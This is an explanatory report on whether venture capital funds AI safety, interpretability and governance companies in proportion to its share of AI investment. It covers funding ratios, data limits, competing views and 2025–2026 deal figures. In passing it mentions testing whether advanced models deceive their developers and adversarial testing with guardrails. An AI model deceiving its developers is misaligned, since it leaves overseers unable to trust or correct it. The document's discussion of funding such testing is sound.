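# Whether venture capital funds AI safety, explainability and responsibility in proportion to its share of AI investment

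## What the question asks and what can be measured

Venture capital is money that investors put into young private companies in exchange for shares they hope to sell later at a large gain. It has become one of the main ways of funding artificial intelligence. AI companies took in about $259 billion in 2025, 61% of all venture investment worldwide, according to *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, a brief from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation for economic policy. Venture investors also fund many of a much smaller group of companies, which sell tools and research meant to keep AI systems from doing harm, explain how they reach their outputs, or help organisations use them lawfully. Whether investors fund this work in proportion to their stake in AI as a whole has no single answer, because "safety" and "in proportion" each have several reasonable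 meanings, and the answer can be yes under some and no under others.

### How a venture firm works

A venture firm mostly invests other people's money. It raises a fund, a legal partnership with a fixed life, from limited partners: pension funds, university endowments, insurers, the investment offices of rich families, and sovereign wealth funds. The firm picks the companies, and the limited partners take no part in day-to-day decisions. According to the yearbook of the US venture industry's trade association (NVCA, 2026), the firm calls for the money in pieces as it finds companies. A limited partner that commits $10 million might pay $500,000 in one quarter and $1.2 million two quarters later, and one that misses a call can forfeit its stake in the fund.

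Companies raise this money in rounds. A seed round pays for a prototype and the first engineers. Series A comes once the product has some customers, Series B and C pay for expansion, and later rounds fund established private companies as they prepare for a sale or a stock-market listing. The letters have no fixed end (Databricks, a data and AI company, raised a $1 billion Series K in 2025), and they are a poor guide to size. Half the US companies that raised seed money in 2025 were valued above $16 million before the investment, which NVCA says would have been a healthy valuation for a Series A ten years earlier.

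Each funding round sets a price for the company. If an investor puts $10 million into a company valued at $40 million beforehand, the company is worth $50 million afterwards and the investor owns a fifth of it. Later rounds create new shares and reduce existing shareholders' stakes, so a founder who begins with 100% might hold 70% after the seed round, 50% after Series A and 35% after Series B. Venture firms hold money back to invest in those later rounds; NVCA's *What is Venture Capital?* puts the reserve at three or four times the first investment. The lead investor usually gets a board seat, and investors' shares typically carry a veto over new fundraising, acquisitions and changes to the company's charter. Investors could use these powers to press a company on safety.

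Venture investors generally get no cash until an exit, when the company is sold or listed on a stock exchange. Every investment is therefore a bet that somebody will later pay more for the shares. The venture firm keeps part of the profit and passes the rest to its limited partners. In the United States in 2025, 1,396 of 1,463 exits were mergers and acquisitions. The 49 stock exchange listings were worth $105.2 billion, nearly as much as all the acquisitions with a disclosed price.

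"Venture capital" describes a kind of deal better than a kind of investor. When an operating company such as a chip maker buys shares in a startup, the purchase counts as corporate venture capital. Deals with at least one corporate investor made up 57.7% of US deal value in 2025. Hedge funds and sovereign wealth funds also invest in venture deals. In the press release for its yearbook, NVCA (2026) attributes 83% of 2025's $320 billion in deal value to these "nontraditional" investors. That percentage must include the full value of every deal they joined, since NVCA conservatively estimates that they invested only $80 billion to a little over $100 billion themselves.

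Venture figures exclude AI funding that doesn't buy shares in startups. When a company pays its own researchers or builds its own data centre, that is ordinary corporate spending, even if the company also makes venture investments. Governments pay for university research, public institutes and computing facilities. Grant-makers fund work without taking ownership in return. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes one example, the AI Safety Fund, which gives money to universities and research groups. Leading AI developers and philanthropic partners set up the fund in late 2023 with over $10 million.

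Corporate and public spending on AI is large enough to change any comparison. *Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence* (Fonteneau, Mollins and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the 27 EU countries invested between 220 and 294 billion euros in AI in 2023, about 73% of it private. The largest part went to skills, a category that includes specialists' pay and corporate training. According to the OECD brief, the top of that range is 2.4 times the venture capital that AI firms worldwide received in the same year. The main estimate, 257 billion euros, is a little over twice that venture capital.

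### What counts as safety

Alice, based in New York and Tel Aviv, is one company that sells AI safety. It offers adversarial testing, which means sending a model hostile requests to find those that produce harmful answers. It also offers guardrails, which are filters that block such requests or answers while the model is running. Its customers include large enterprises and the developers of the most advanced models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Alice raises $140M as its AI security business grows more than 500%* (2026).

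Explainability, or interpretability, covers methods for showing why a model gave an output and for working out what happens inside it. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* presents Silico, a product that breaks a model's internal activity into parts people can interpret. A developer can then check whether a prediction rests on something real or on an accident of the training data. For instance, a model that reads X-rays might have learned to recognise the hospital's label on the image instead of the disease. Goodfire also markets Silico as a way to make models more capable, so investment in the company is not purely safety funding.

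Responsible AI refers to practices and tools meant to make AI use fair, accountable, lawful and open to audit. Credo AI's *Measurable Trust for Every AI System* describes software that keeps a register of every AI system in an organisation, assesses the risks of each and stores evidence for auditors. Its "policy packs" cover the EU's AI Act and the risk framework of NIST, the US standards agency. According to an entry in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, the packs turn laws, standards and a company's own rules into a standard set of assessment requirements and reports. A bank could use these tools without changing the models it buys.

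How much venture money goes to "safety" depends on which companies count as safety companies. The narrow count includes only companies, such as Goodfire, whose main work is alignment (getting a model to pursue what its developers intend), interpretability, or testing for dangerous behaviour. The market count adds companies, such as Credo AI, that sell AI evaluation, monitoring, guardrails and governance tools. The wide count also adds AI security companies, which protect AI systems and the organisations that use them against attack and misuse, and model developers that name safety as their purpose, of which Anthropic is the best known.

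The closest thing to a public market count is New Market Pitch's *What are the fundraising trends in the AI safety market?*, a market-research publisher's list of funding rounds from January 2024 to spring 2026. A company qualifies if more than 80% of its activity goes into reducing harm and failure in AI systems. The list includes only share sales of $300,000 or more with a published amount, and it excludes grants, general cybersecurity firms and the leading model developers. But it includes Noma Security, Prompt Security and Protect AI, which mainly protect companies' AI systems from attack, so its total is a market count that also covers a good part of the wide count.

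Alice would be hard to classify under any rule. Its testing and guardrails fit the market count, but it might fail an 80% test because it calls itself a "trust, safety, and security company" and spent most of its first decade tracking fraud and extremism on consumer platforms. Whether to include Alice matters because its latest round was $140 million, while the median round on New Market Pitch's list in 2025 was $9 million.

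A company's legal form can matter as much as its product in determining whether its funding counts as venture capital. Apollo Research tests advanced models for dangerous behaviour and would fall in the narrow count. In January 2026 it announced that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor, an organisation that holds money on behalf of a project, to become a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose in its charter (Apollo Research, 2026). A corporation can sell shares, which a sponsored project ordinarily cannot. Venture capital could therefore replace grants as the source of funding for the same research.

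### Three readings of "in proportion"

One way to take the question is to look only at venture money and ask what part of it goes to safety. The result is the safety share:

> Safety share = venture money going to safety companies ÷ all venture money going to AI companies

Anyone who calls the safety share low still has to say what it is low compared with. The representation ratio supplies a comparison, with everybody else who pays for AI:

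> Representation ratio = (venture money for safety ÷ all money for safety) ÷ (venture money for AI ÷ all money for AI)

A ratio of 1 means that venture capital carries exactly the same share of safety funding as of AI investment.

Venture capital can put a small share of its AI money into safety and still supply more than its proportional part of all safety funding, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the world invests $1,000 billion in AI in a year, of which venture capital supplies $200 billion. All funders together spend $4 billion on safety, of which venture investors supply $1 billion. The safety share of venture capital's AI investment is 1 ÷ 200, or 0.5%. Venture capital provides 25% of the safety money and 20% of the AI money, so its representation ratio is 25 ÷ 20, or 1.25.

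A little algebra removes the air of paradox. Rearranging the formula gives the same ratio as the safety share of venture money divided by the safety share of all AI money, here 0.5% ÷ 0.4%. The ratio is above 1 whenever venture investors devote a larger fraction to safety than AI's funders do on average, however small both fractions are. Changing one thing at a time in the invented example shows what else moves it (amounts in billions of dollars):

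| Case | All AI money | Venture money for AI | All safety money | Venture money for safety | Safety share | Representation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1,000 | 200 | 4 | 1 | 0.5% | 1.25 |
| Foundations add 4 for safety | 1,004 | 200 | 8 | 1 | 0.5% | 0.63 |
| Technology companies add 1,000 for data centres | 2,000 | 200 | 4 | 1 | 0.5% | 2.5 |
| All funders spend heavily on safety, venture investors less so | 1,000 | 200 | 200 | 20 | 10% | 0.5 |

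In the second and third cases, the ratio halves or doubles because of what foundations or technology companies spend, even though venture investors do exactly what they did before. The ratio is therefore a fair description of who pays, but it is a poor measure of how venture investors behave. In the data-centre case it also depends partly on definitions, since an analyst who counts all data-centre construction as AI investment will get a higher ratio than one who leaves it out.

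Both formulas compare money with money, while the remaining reading compares safety spending with a judgement of how much safety work is needed. If the world in the starting case needs $40 billion of safety work a year, actual spending covers only a tenth of that, despite a representation ratio of 1.25. If $3 billion is enough, there is no shortfall. The choice between these estimates depends on how dangerous AI is likely to become and how much good extra money would do, which deal data can't settle. Even a shortfall wouldn't by itself show that venture investors ought to fill it. If the missing work is research that anyone may use for free, a company may have nothing to sell, and a government or foundation may be the more natural funder.

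### Limits of the data

Safety funding is so small that an error that hardly matters for total AI investment can exceed it. For 2025, the data company PitchBook, which supplies NVCA, counted $501.1 billion of venture deals worldwide in all industries, while Preqin, which supplies the OECD, counted $427.1 billion. The $74 billion difference is more than a hundred times what New Market Pitch counted for AI safety companies that year.

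Some rounds never become public, and some become public without an amount. New Market Pitch excludes them, while the OECD fills in some missing amounts with a median value, and its supplier often adds small deals later. Dividing New Market Pitch's safety total by the OECD's AI total therefore somewhat understates the safety share. The effect in dollars is probably modest, because the median AI deal in 2025 was only $5 million, but a single large undisclosed safety round would make it much bigger. Valuations can be missing even when the amount raised is public. Alice's announcement gave no valuation, and The Next Web's *Alice raises $140mn to stress-test the models Anthropic and Google ship* reports press estimates from $700 million to nearly $1 billion. If those estimates include the new investment, the new investors own between 14% and 20% of the company.

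Labels are a deeper problem, because companies largely choose their own. The OECD's method note, *Preqin data*, explains that analysts identify AI companies partly from Preqin's categories and partly by searching descriptions of companies' activities for keywords such as "machine learning" or "neural network". They then sort the companies into 20 industries, which include "digital security" and "food and beverages" but have no category for safety, explainability or responsible AI. The model developers Anthropic, Mistral and X.AI are listed under "IT infrastructure and hosting". Anyone who wants a total for safety investment has to build it company by company, mostly from the companies' own descriptions of themselves. The data also do not show whether investors in ordinary AI companies asked about safety before investing, which the OECD lists as a subject for future study.

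Safety spending is hardest to measure at companies that also build models. When such a company raises money, the databases record a single sum and don't separate out the part that will pay safety researchers. Fonteneau and colleagues had the same problem with AI investment in general, because private companies often don't disclose the details and figures for firms with several activities are difficult to interpret. If a developer that names safety as its purpose raises $10 billion and spends $300 million of it on safety, the market count records zero, which is $300 million too low, and the wide count records the full $10 billion, which is $9.7 billion too high. Including the true figure in the starting case above, both as venture money for safety and as part of all safety money, would raise the representation ratio from 1.25 to about 1.5. Nobody outside the company can make that correction,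 because developers also have revenue from customers and do not publish which dollars pay for which team.

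## Three answers and the case for each

People who agree on how much venture money reaches safety companies may still disagree about whether it is enough, and three positions recur. The first is that venture capital funds too little safety, because investors profit from AI without paying for most of the harm it does. The second is that investors will fund any safety product customers want to buy, so the field lacks companies rather than capital. The third is that venture capital is the wrong source of money for much of this work, because customers' wishes would distort it, and that grants, governments and AI developers should pay instead. Several writers who defend one position concede something to another.

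### Venture capital funds too little safety

The argument starts from externalities, the costs and benefits of a decision that fall on people who took no part in it. A company that maximises profit ignores these effects.

A developer bears only part of the harm its systems do. When somebody uses AI to make sexual images of another person without consent, an example in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the victim suffers the psychological and social harm. The developer has even less reason to prevent harm that is spread thinly, arrives late or is hard to trace. A company also cannot pay out more than it owns. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) concludes that the largest listed companies could meet a legal liability of $20 billion, but many AI startups plausibly could not.

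Safety research also benefits rivals, who can copy a published method without paying to develop it. Trout expects this to hold back exploratory research most, because the costs come early and the results are ideas, which spread more easily than machines. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) applies the same reasoning to tests of advanced models. Researchers, regulators and corporate buyers all use a good test, but whoever builds it gets only a fraction of its value.

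An example with invented numbers combines the two effects. A safety project would cost a developer $10 million. It would prevent $30 million of expected harm from the developer's own model and, once a rival had copied the method, another $30 million from the rival's. If lawsuits and lost customers make each company bear a fifth of the harm its model does, the developer would gain only $6 million from the project. It would therefore turn the project down, even though the project would prevent $60 million of expected harm in total.

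Venture investors have no financial reason to want the project either, because the value of their shares in the developer depends on its profits. If they back a startup to do the work instead, the developer will pay that startup at most $6 million.

Competition adds to the problem, because a company that delays a model for more testing can lose customers to a less careful rival. According to Trout, venture funding increases this pressure. In 2025 investors valued OpenAI at about 75 times its last annual revenue and xAI at about 800 times, which makes sense only if they expected an enormous market. A startup that grows more slowly than it promised may lose its backers, and its managers are likely to worry more about that than about a rare catastrophe.

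Trout thinks markets neglect some kinds of safety but not others. A developer whose models stopped inventing facts would win customers, so developers work hard on that problem. The shortfall should be largest for rare disasters, where spending brings no reliable advantage over competitors. In a survey of machine-learning experts that Trout cites, 70% said safety research should have more or much more priority than it does. When the question's examples of safety research included work on biased AI decisions, the total stayed the same but fewer people chose "much more". Trout reads this as a sign that catastrophic risk is the neglected part. The evidence is indirect because the survey measured what researchers want, not what extra money would achieve.

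Little of this literature deals with venture investors. In a literature review for a research fellowship, Adekoya (2025) found few public AI safety policies at four leading US venture firms and suggested tying funding to safety milestones. Adekoya infers the firms' priorities from public statements and lobbying, so the review cannot show what partners ask for in board meetings. Two of the four, Sequoia Capital and Andreessen Horowitz, invested in the $1 billion funding round of Safe Superintelligence, a developer whose stated purpose is safety.

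Holders of this view can argue that customer demand has the same gap as developers' spending, because a bank, for example, buys protection for itself and not for strangers. This is their answer to the claim that investors fund whatever customers buy. They can also answer those who would leave safety to governments and foundations by pointing out that venture investors hold board seats and vetoes in the companies that create the risk, and collect much of the profit.

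### How much would be enough

The best-known proposal for a level of safety spending comes from Bengio, Hinton and colleagues in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023; published in *Science* in 2024). They called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They describe this as comparable to funding for capabilities, but give no calculation for the fraction. Eligible work ranges from interpretability and tests for dangerous abilities to reducing bias and defending against AI-enabled attacks.

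Other proposals count computing power. OpenAI pledged in 2023 to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured by then on aligning superintelligent systems over four years, and later disbanded the team responsible. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks where extra computing power for safety should come from. Gan models a developer that starts by using 50% of its computing power to make its AI more capable, 45% to serve customers and 5% for safety. Taking from either of the first two uses means giving up something the developer's investors are paying for. Customers would get less service now if the extra came from their share, or wait longer for better AI if it came from capability research. The wait is worse for them only if they would gain a lot from getting the better AI early.

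Economists who start from the value of human life reach far larger sums. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, uses the figure of about $10 million per life that US policymakers apply. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, or $5,000 a year over twenty years, which is roughly 5% of GDP. Jones's fuller model supports spending at least 1% of GDP a year in most scenarios, even with no weight on future generations. For the United States, 1% is about $300 billion, more than all the venture money that AI companies worldwide received in 2025. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that a planner acting for everyone would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to remove the risk entirely, even on estimates from the most optimistic experts. Research that only lowers the risk would be worth less.

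A company that protects only itself would limit its safety spending much more tightly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) borrows a result that Gordon and Loeb derived for information security in 2002. Under broad assumptions, a company should never spend more than about 37% of the loss it expects, and should often spend far less, because each additional dollar removes less risk. If a company expects its AI agents to cost it $1 million in accidents, it should spend at most about $370,000 on preventing them. Bengio and colleagues propose a similar fraction, one third, but as a minimum share of a research budget rather than a maximum share of the company's own expected losses.

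Bengio and colleagues did not address investors, and their benchmark does not apply directly to a venture portfolio. Suppose a fund puts $100 million into ten AI companies, each of which spends 40% of the money on research and development and a third of that on safety. Every company meets the benchmark and about $13 million goes to safety work, yet the fund's safety share is zero because none of the ten is a safety company. Another fund could put $34 million into safety startups and $66 million into developers that spend nothing on safety. It would seem to meet the benchmark even though none of its developers did. Many AI companies also build on another company's model. A startup that uses one to sort invoices has testing to do, but little alignment research. The benchmark therefore makes most sense as a condition that investors could set for each model developer they own.

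Investors could set such a condition only if they had figures that developers mostly don't publish. *AI Governance through Markets* (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) proposes standard disclosures. Developers of large models would report every quarter what they spend on computing for each stage of training, for safety work and for serving customers, and would describe the results of adversarial tests. Investors would use the reports in due diligence, the checks they make before buying shares. Companies with lower risks would attract capital on better terms, which would give their rivals a reason to lower their own risks.

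The proposal relies on investors' dislike of uncertainty, which Moreira Tomei and colleagues express as a formula for the risk-adjusted value (RAV) of an investment:

> RAV = E(X) − λσ(X)

Here E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) measures how widely the possible returns vary, and λ measures how averse the investor is to that variation. If a company's expected return is $20 million, σ(X) is $10 million and λ is 0.5, the investment is worth $15 million to the investor. If the company can show that its systems are less likely to fail, and σ(X) falls to $6 million, the investment is worth $17 million. But the formula counts only the investor's own returns. Moreira Tomei and colleagues acknowledge that E(X) omits externalities unless somebody adds them. Disclosure would therefore draw investors' attention to accidents that lead to fines or lost sales, but not to harm that costs the company nothing.

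They also calculate that 1% of the roughly $33 trillion managed by hedge funds, private equity firms, sovereign wealth funds and US pension funds would be $330 billion. They set this beside the $46 million that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy allocated to AI safety in 2023, but acknowledge that the two sums are not comparable. An investment that takes account of safety differs from a grant that pays for it. Two further features limit the proposal's likely effect on venture capital. It asks less of startups, for whom compliance is a heavier burden, and its example of investor pressure is BP after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which had already wiped out 55% of the company's market value.

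### Investors fund the safety that customers buy

Geoff Ralston was president of the startup programme Y Combinator from 2019 to 2022 and then founded the Safe AI Fund, which invests in early-stage safety companies. In *How profits can drive AI safety*, he argues that people adopt a technology once they trust it, so safety can be sold. About five billion passengers a year board aeroplanes without worrying, because decades of engineering made flying safe. He sees a closer parallel in cybersecurity, which he describes as a $300 billion industry that companies need to do business online at scale. The fund's investments include Lucid Computing, whose technology proves where an AI computation took place, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which develops insurance standards for AI agents and employs Trout.

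Lysander Mawby and Josh Landes make a longer case in *AI safety needs startups*, an essay for BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. They concede that markets are "terrible at pricing safety" but favour startups anyway, partly because of the venture capital available. They put venture investment in AI at about $190 billion in 2025 (the OECD's count is higher) and note that one company, Flapping Airplanes, raised $180 million in a single round, comparable to what some of the largest safety grant-makers give in a year. They also argue that sales test whether work is useful, because a startup soon learns if nobody wants its product, whereas a researcher who persuades grant-makers can spend years on the wrong problem.

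Distribution matters as much to them. An executive who would never read a paper on interpretability can still buy a monitoring tool, and once such tools are on sale, a government can require companies to use them. Mawby and Landes compare AI with card payments, where the shop's payment processor, the card network and the bank can each try to stop fraud. A request to an AI model likewise passes through several companies' systems, and a safety product could work in any of them.

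A formal model gives this view partial support. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, describes one AI provider whose model several competing firms use. They might be travel agencies with chatbots that sometimes give customers bad legal advice. Each agency's cost per unit sold is

> c = a + b ÷ n^β

where n is the amount of safety training data behind its chatbot, b sets how expensive the remaining errors are, β sets how fast training reduces them, and a is the cost with a perfectly trained model. If β is 0.5, four times as much data halves the cost of errors. The provider does some safety training and negotiates a fee with each agency, and then the agencies add training of their own and compete for customers. An agency that cuts its errors takes sales from its rivals. As a result, the agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise the profits of their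 industry as a whole. The provider may spend too little, because its fees return only part of the value its safety work creates.

If Tsoy is right, safety startups should find willing buyers among companies that deploy AI. Much of the market count consists of startups that sell to those companies. Mainstream investors have backed such startups. For example, Braintrust, which sells AI evaluation tools, raised $80 million in February 2026, according to New Market Pitch's *AI Safety*. But Tsoy's model covers everyday errors and excludes catastrophes, and it counts harm to outsiders only when that harm costs somebody in the market money.

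A startup can overcome one of the externalities by selling the same method to competing developers. In the invented example, the $10 million project was worth $6 million to the developer and would be worth the same to its rival. Neither would pay for it alone, but a startup that sold the method to both could collect up to $12 million. It would have to stop them from copying the method, and it still could not charge for preventing the other $48 million of harm, which falls on people who are not its customers.

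If capital and customers are both available, the field lacks founders. Profitable gaps can stay open for years. Mawby and Landes point out that online payments had existed since the 1990s when Stripe, now a large payments company, began in 2010 to make them easy for programmers to add. The research organisation Apart made a similar argument in early 2024. Its essay *AI safety needs to scale, and here's how you can do it* compared more than $67 billion of yearly investment in AI development with $250 million for safety, and treated the gap as an opening for new companies. A reader objected that the larger sum already included a good deal of work on reliability, security and monitoring, and the reply was "You are completely right". Part of the gap that critics of venture capital complain about may therefore come from how the work is labelled.

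Apollo Research made a narrower claim when it became a public benefit corporation. *The case for AGI safety products* argues that some safety tools both reduce serious risks and make money, and that billion-dollar companies selling them will probably emerge as AI becomes able to carry out long research projects. It makes this argument less confidently for systems far beyond that level.

BlueDot Impact's essay responds to fears about the profit motive by arguing that charities have distortions of their own. Researchers chase prestigious publications and try to please grant-makers, and few people notice when their work goes unused. The essay concedes that companies will keep some discoveries secret, but argues that a secret method is better than one nobody invented. It also cites Volvo, which gave away its patent on the three-point seat belt. Ralston sets a clearer limit on what companies seeking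 profit can do, judging them unlikely to solve the gravest dangers, including misaligned systems that threaten human existence. Ralston thinks these dangers need public investment and international cooperation.

### Grants, governments and developers should pay

Kat Woods, who gives career advice on AI safety, tells would-be founders that they can start a company but should try a non-profit first. Her reason, quoted in *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?*, an essay that argues the other side, is that non-profits "slightly distort your incentives" while for-profits "massively" do. Grant-makers usually want to improve the world, even if they are wrong about how, whereas customers mostly want to improve their own lives soon. Venture capital lets an organisation move faster, but that doesn't help if it is moving in the wrong direction.

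Investors can distort safety work without anyone acting in bad faith. A startup might, for example, test whether advanced models deceive their developers. Perhaps five companies in the world would buy such a test, while thousands would buy a filter that stops a chatbot from insulting customers. The startup's investors need a large exit, so they press for the filter. The founders agree because they expect revenue from filters to pay for research on deception later, but each year they find another reason to postpone that research. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, has voiced concern about this kind of drift in an essay that lists it among the main objections to its own position. Apollo later became a company itself, so he evidently thinks the danger is manageable, at least for some products.

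Critics cite OpenAI most often. It began in 2015 as a non-profit, created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and by 2024 had dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing. About half of its safety researchers left that year, and critics attribute the departures to the low priority of safety. This history shows that commercial pressure can weaken a safety mission. It is weaker evidence about startups that sell audits, because they don't need billions of dollars for computing and aren't racing to build the most capable model.

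Critics who answered the pro-startup essays online objected that a safety company can leave the world worse off than if it had never existed, for instance by becoming a developer of powerful models itself, whereas a charity that fails has usually just wasted money. Some also argued that everyday failures limit the use of AI, and that if safety products make models reliable enough for surveillance or mass persuasion, companies and governments will use them for those purposes. A defender of startups replied that Anthropic was the strongest example of a safety company speeding up AI development, but that it had also argued for limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and that too few other safety companies had sped up development to call it a pattern.

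Founders can try to guard against drift through a company's legal form. Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, describes OpenAI's former structure, in which a non-profit parent held control, caps limited what investors and employees could earn, and rules required managers to put safety before profit. In late 2024 OpenAI announced plans to overhaul it, and critics called on the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene. Such a structure helps only while the people who can change it, or the officials who supervise them, want to keep it. Apart's essay more modestly advises founders to take investment late and keep control of the company, because "investors invest for profit".

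Even a startup that never drifted from its mission would have trouble selling research that is valuable because everybody uses it. *The Benchmark Ceiling* concludes that there will be too few tests for advanced models unless governments or the industry jointly pay for them. The problem grows as models improve, because test-makers must keep writing harder questions while receiving only part of the benefit. Trout likewise calls public grants essential for exploratory safety research.

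Trout also proposes making developers pay by having governments require them to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. Because the mutual would pay for any member's disaster, it would have a reason to fund safety research that helps all members and to insist that careless ones improve. Trout's model is the US nuclear industry, where plant operators set up a joint body to inspect one another's plants after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Their mutual insurer now uses those inspections to set premiums. Trout works in AI insurance, although the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company did not fund the paper.

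Public money can also reach companies. Bengio and colleagues suggest prizes and advance market commitments, in which a government promises, before a product exists, to buy it if it meets a stated standard. Startups and their investors would do the work, but the government would decide what counted as success. Ralston and Woods could accept this equally readily.

People who hold this view can tell those who want more venture money for safety that a larger safety share might consist mostly of chatbot filters. They can tell the champions of startups that comparing venture capital's billions with grant-makers' millions is useful only if both would buy the same work. Their own remedy is limited, though, because philanthropic money for AI safety comes from a few funders, and Woods accepts that a founder they have all turned down may have to start a company.

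### The facts in dispute

Apart from how dangerous AI will become, the three views part mainly on four factual questions.

Ralston, Mawby and Landes disagree with Trout and Woods about how much of the important safety work companies can sell. The first group expects a growing market across most uses of AI. Trout and Woods expect customers to pay for preventing everyday failures and to leave the prevention of rare disasters to others. What safety startups sell, and to whom, is evidence for judging between these views.

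A low safety share of AI investment could mean that investors neglect safety or that too few founders start safety companies. If investors neglect safety, safety startups with working products and paying customers should find it harder to raise money than similar AI companies do. If founders are scarce, investors should be competing to invest in the few good safety companies.

To test fairly whether companies stay focused on safety after taking venture money, researchers would need to follow many startups over several years, because single cases such as OpenAI aren't enough. They would also need to compare the startups with grant-funded organisations, since those lose focus on safety too.

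How much venture capital adds to safety depends on whether the work would have happened without it. If customers would otherwise have built the same tools themselves, it adds little, however much of it goes to safety. If grant funding cannot grow, even money spent with distorted aims may add a lot. The effect also depends on where startups find their staff. Mawby and Landes defend commercial secrecy on the assumption that startups bring new people into the field. But if startups mostly hire researchers away from non-profits, spending on safety could rise while the amount of research open to everyone falls.

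## How venture investment in AI is divided

Safety's share of AI venture investment depends on which companies and deals count towards the AI total. The OECD brief is the fullest public account for 2025. It covers more than 33,000 AI firms and nearly 85,000 transactions since 2012, and includes corporate venture capital. In 2025, AI companies received $258.7 billion of the $427.1 billion that venture investors put into all startups.

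AI's 61% share was double its share in 2022, but in dollars AI funding had only returned to its 2021 peak. AI companies raised $257.3 billion in 2021, when venture investment in all industries passed $800 billion, but less than half as much in 2023 ($123.6 billion). Funding for startups outside AI fell from more than $540 billion in 2021 to about $168 billion in 2025. These swings can distort any trend in the safety share. The same amount of safety funding would have been twice as large a share of AI venture money in 2023 as in 2025.

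### What the companies do

For most of this period, transport attracted the most money. AI companies working on mobility and autonomous vehicles raised $147.4 billion from 2012 to 2022, and 94% of it went to companies in the United States and China. IT infrastructure and hosting overtook every other industry around 2023, and its funding more than doubled between 2024 and 2025.

| Industry of the AI company | Raised in 2025 | Share of AI venture money | Earlier years |
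|---|---|---|---|
| IT infrastructure and hosting | $109.3 billion | 42% | $47.4 billion in 2024 |
| Healthcare, drugs and biotechnology | $20 billion | 8% | $25 billion in 2021, $12 billion in 2023 |
| All other industries together | about $129 billion | 50% | |

The infrastructure category includes Databricks, which sells data systems, and model developers such as Anthropic. The OECD treats it as only a rough indicator of investment in computing capacity. The OECD also publishes a total for generative AI, systems that produce text, images or other content, which rose from $2.8 billion in 2022 to $35.3 billion in 2025, or 14% of AI venture investment. That total covers companies in many industries, so subtracting it from the infrastructure figure would not show how much went into data centres.

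PitchBook sorts AI companies into horizontal platforms (which serve many industries), vertical applications (which serve one) and autonomous machines. According to PitchBook's *A Fork in the Road* (2025), platforms raised far more money than either of the other groups, even as deals in those groups became more frequent. A tool that monitors any company's chatbots would presumably count as a platform, alongside products many times its size.

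### Large deals and small ones

The average AI deal in 2025 was worth $35.8 million, while the median was $5 million. A few very large deals can pull the average this far above the median. In 2025 the five largest AI deals came to nearly $63 billion, about a quarter of the total. Deals of more than $1 billion made up almost half of the total, and all mega-deals (those above $100 million) made up 73%. All smaller deals worldwide came to about $70 billion combined.

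Early-stage deals, which include seed rounds in the OECD's data, made up just over 75% of AI deals in 2025 but have consistently accounted for only about a quarter of the value. They averaged $11.8 million, compared with $131 million for later-stage deals.

This affects what counts as a fair comparison for safety companies, many of which are young. If a group of safety startups has raised only early-stage money, one could compare that amount with the roughly $65 billion that went to early-stage AI companies to see how the group does against other startups. Its share would be about four times as large as its share of the full $258.7 billion, which would measure how much of the whole AI boom it represents.

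### The surge of 2026

Venture investment grew so fast in 2026 that the 2025 figures are a poor guide to its scale. KPMG's *Venture Pulse Q2 2026* (2026), which uses PitchBook's data, puts worldwide investment at $332.9 billion in the first quarter and $227.4 billion in the second. The first quarter included a $122 billion round by OpenAI, which was larger than worldwide venture investment in the third quarter of 2025. Anthropic raised $65 billion in the second quarter. Investment slowed to $170.9 billion in the third quarter, according to KPMG. The three quarters add up to about $731 billion, compared with $508 billion in the whole of 2025. The OpenAI and Anthropic rounds account for about a quarter of the $731 billion.

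Crunchbase, another company that tracks startup funding, counted $159 billion of venture investment in the third quarter, of which $102 billion, or 64%, went to AI. International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026) reports that both the total and AI's share had fallen since the second quarter. Yet a record 27 companies raised at least $1 billion, up from 14 in the first quarter and 16 in the second. Databricks and Safe Superintelligence raised the most, at $5 billion each. Half of the money went to companies founded since 2022. Much of it went to physical industries, with the aerospace, robotics, data centre, semiconductor and energy sectors each raising at least $10 billion.

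The concentration is greatest in the United States. US companies raised $412.7 billion in the first half of 2026, of which AI companies raised $355.9 billion, or 86%, according to PitchBook and NVCA's *PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026). That AI total is more than the OECD counted for AI companies worldwide in all of 2025. Five companies raised $195.6 billion in the first quarter, according to that quarter's edition of the *Monitor* (2026). By the end of September, the US total had reached $515.8 billion and AI's share had fallen to 82.7%, according to NVCA (2026), which implies a share of about 70% for the third quarter alone.

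Deals under $100 million fell from 43.8% of US venture investment in 2024 to 33.1% in 2025 and 12.5% in the first half of 2026. The amount invested in them was about $94 billion in 2024, $106 billion in 2025 and $51.4 billion in the first half of 2026, so the annual rate hardly changed between 2025 and 2026. The giant rounds seem to have added to ordinary venture funding rather than replaced it. A safety startup that raised $10 million in both 2025 and 2026 would therefore have received a much smaller share of AI venture money in 2026, even though it had no more trouble raising money than before.

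In a commentary published with the PitchBook and NVCA report, Ginger Chambless of J.P. Morgan describes two kinds of investing. Some firms make a few very large, long-term investments in leading AI developers, and these increasingly resemble the financing of private infrastructure. Others spread smaller sums across many young companies, as venture firms traditionally did. Most safety startups can expect money only from the second group. Safety's share of the combined total is therefore measured mostly against money from deals that a safety startup could never have joined.

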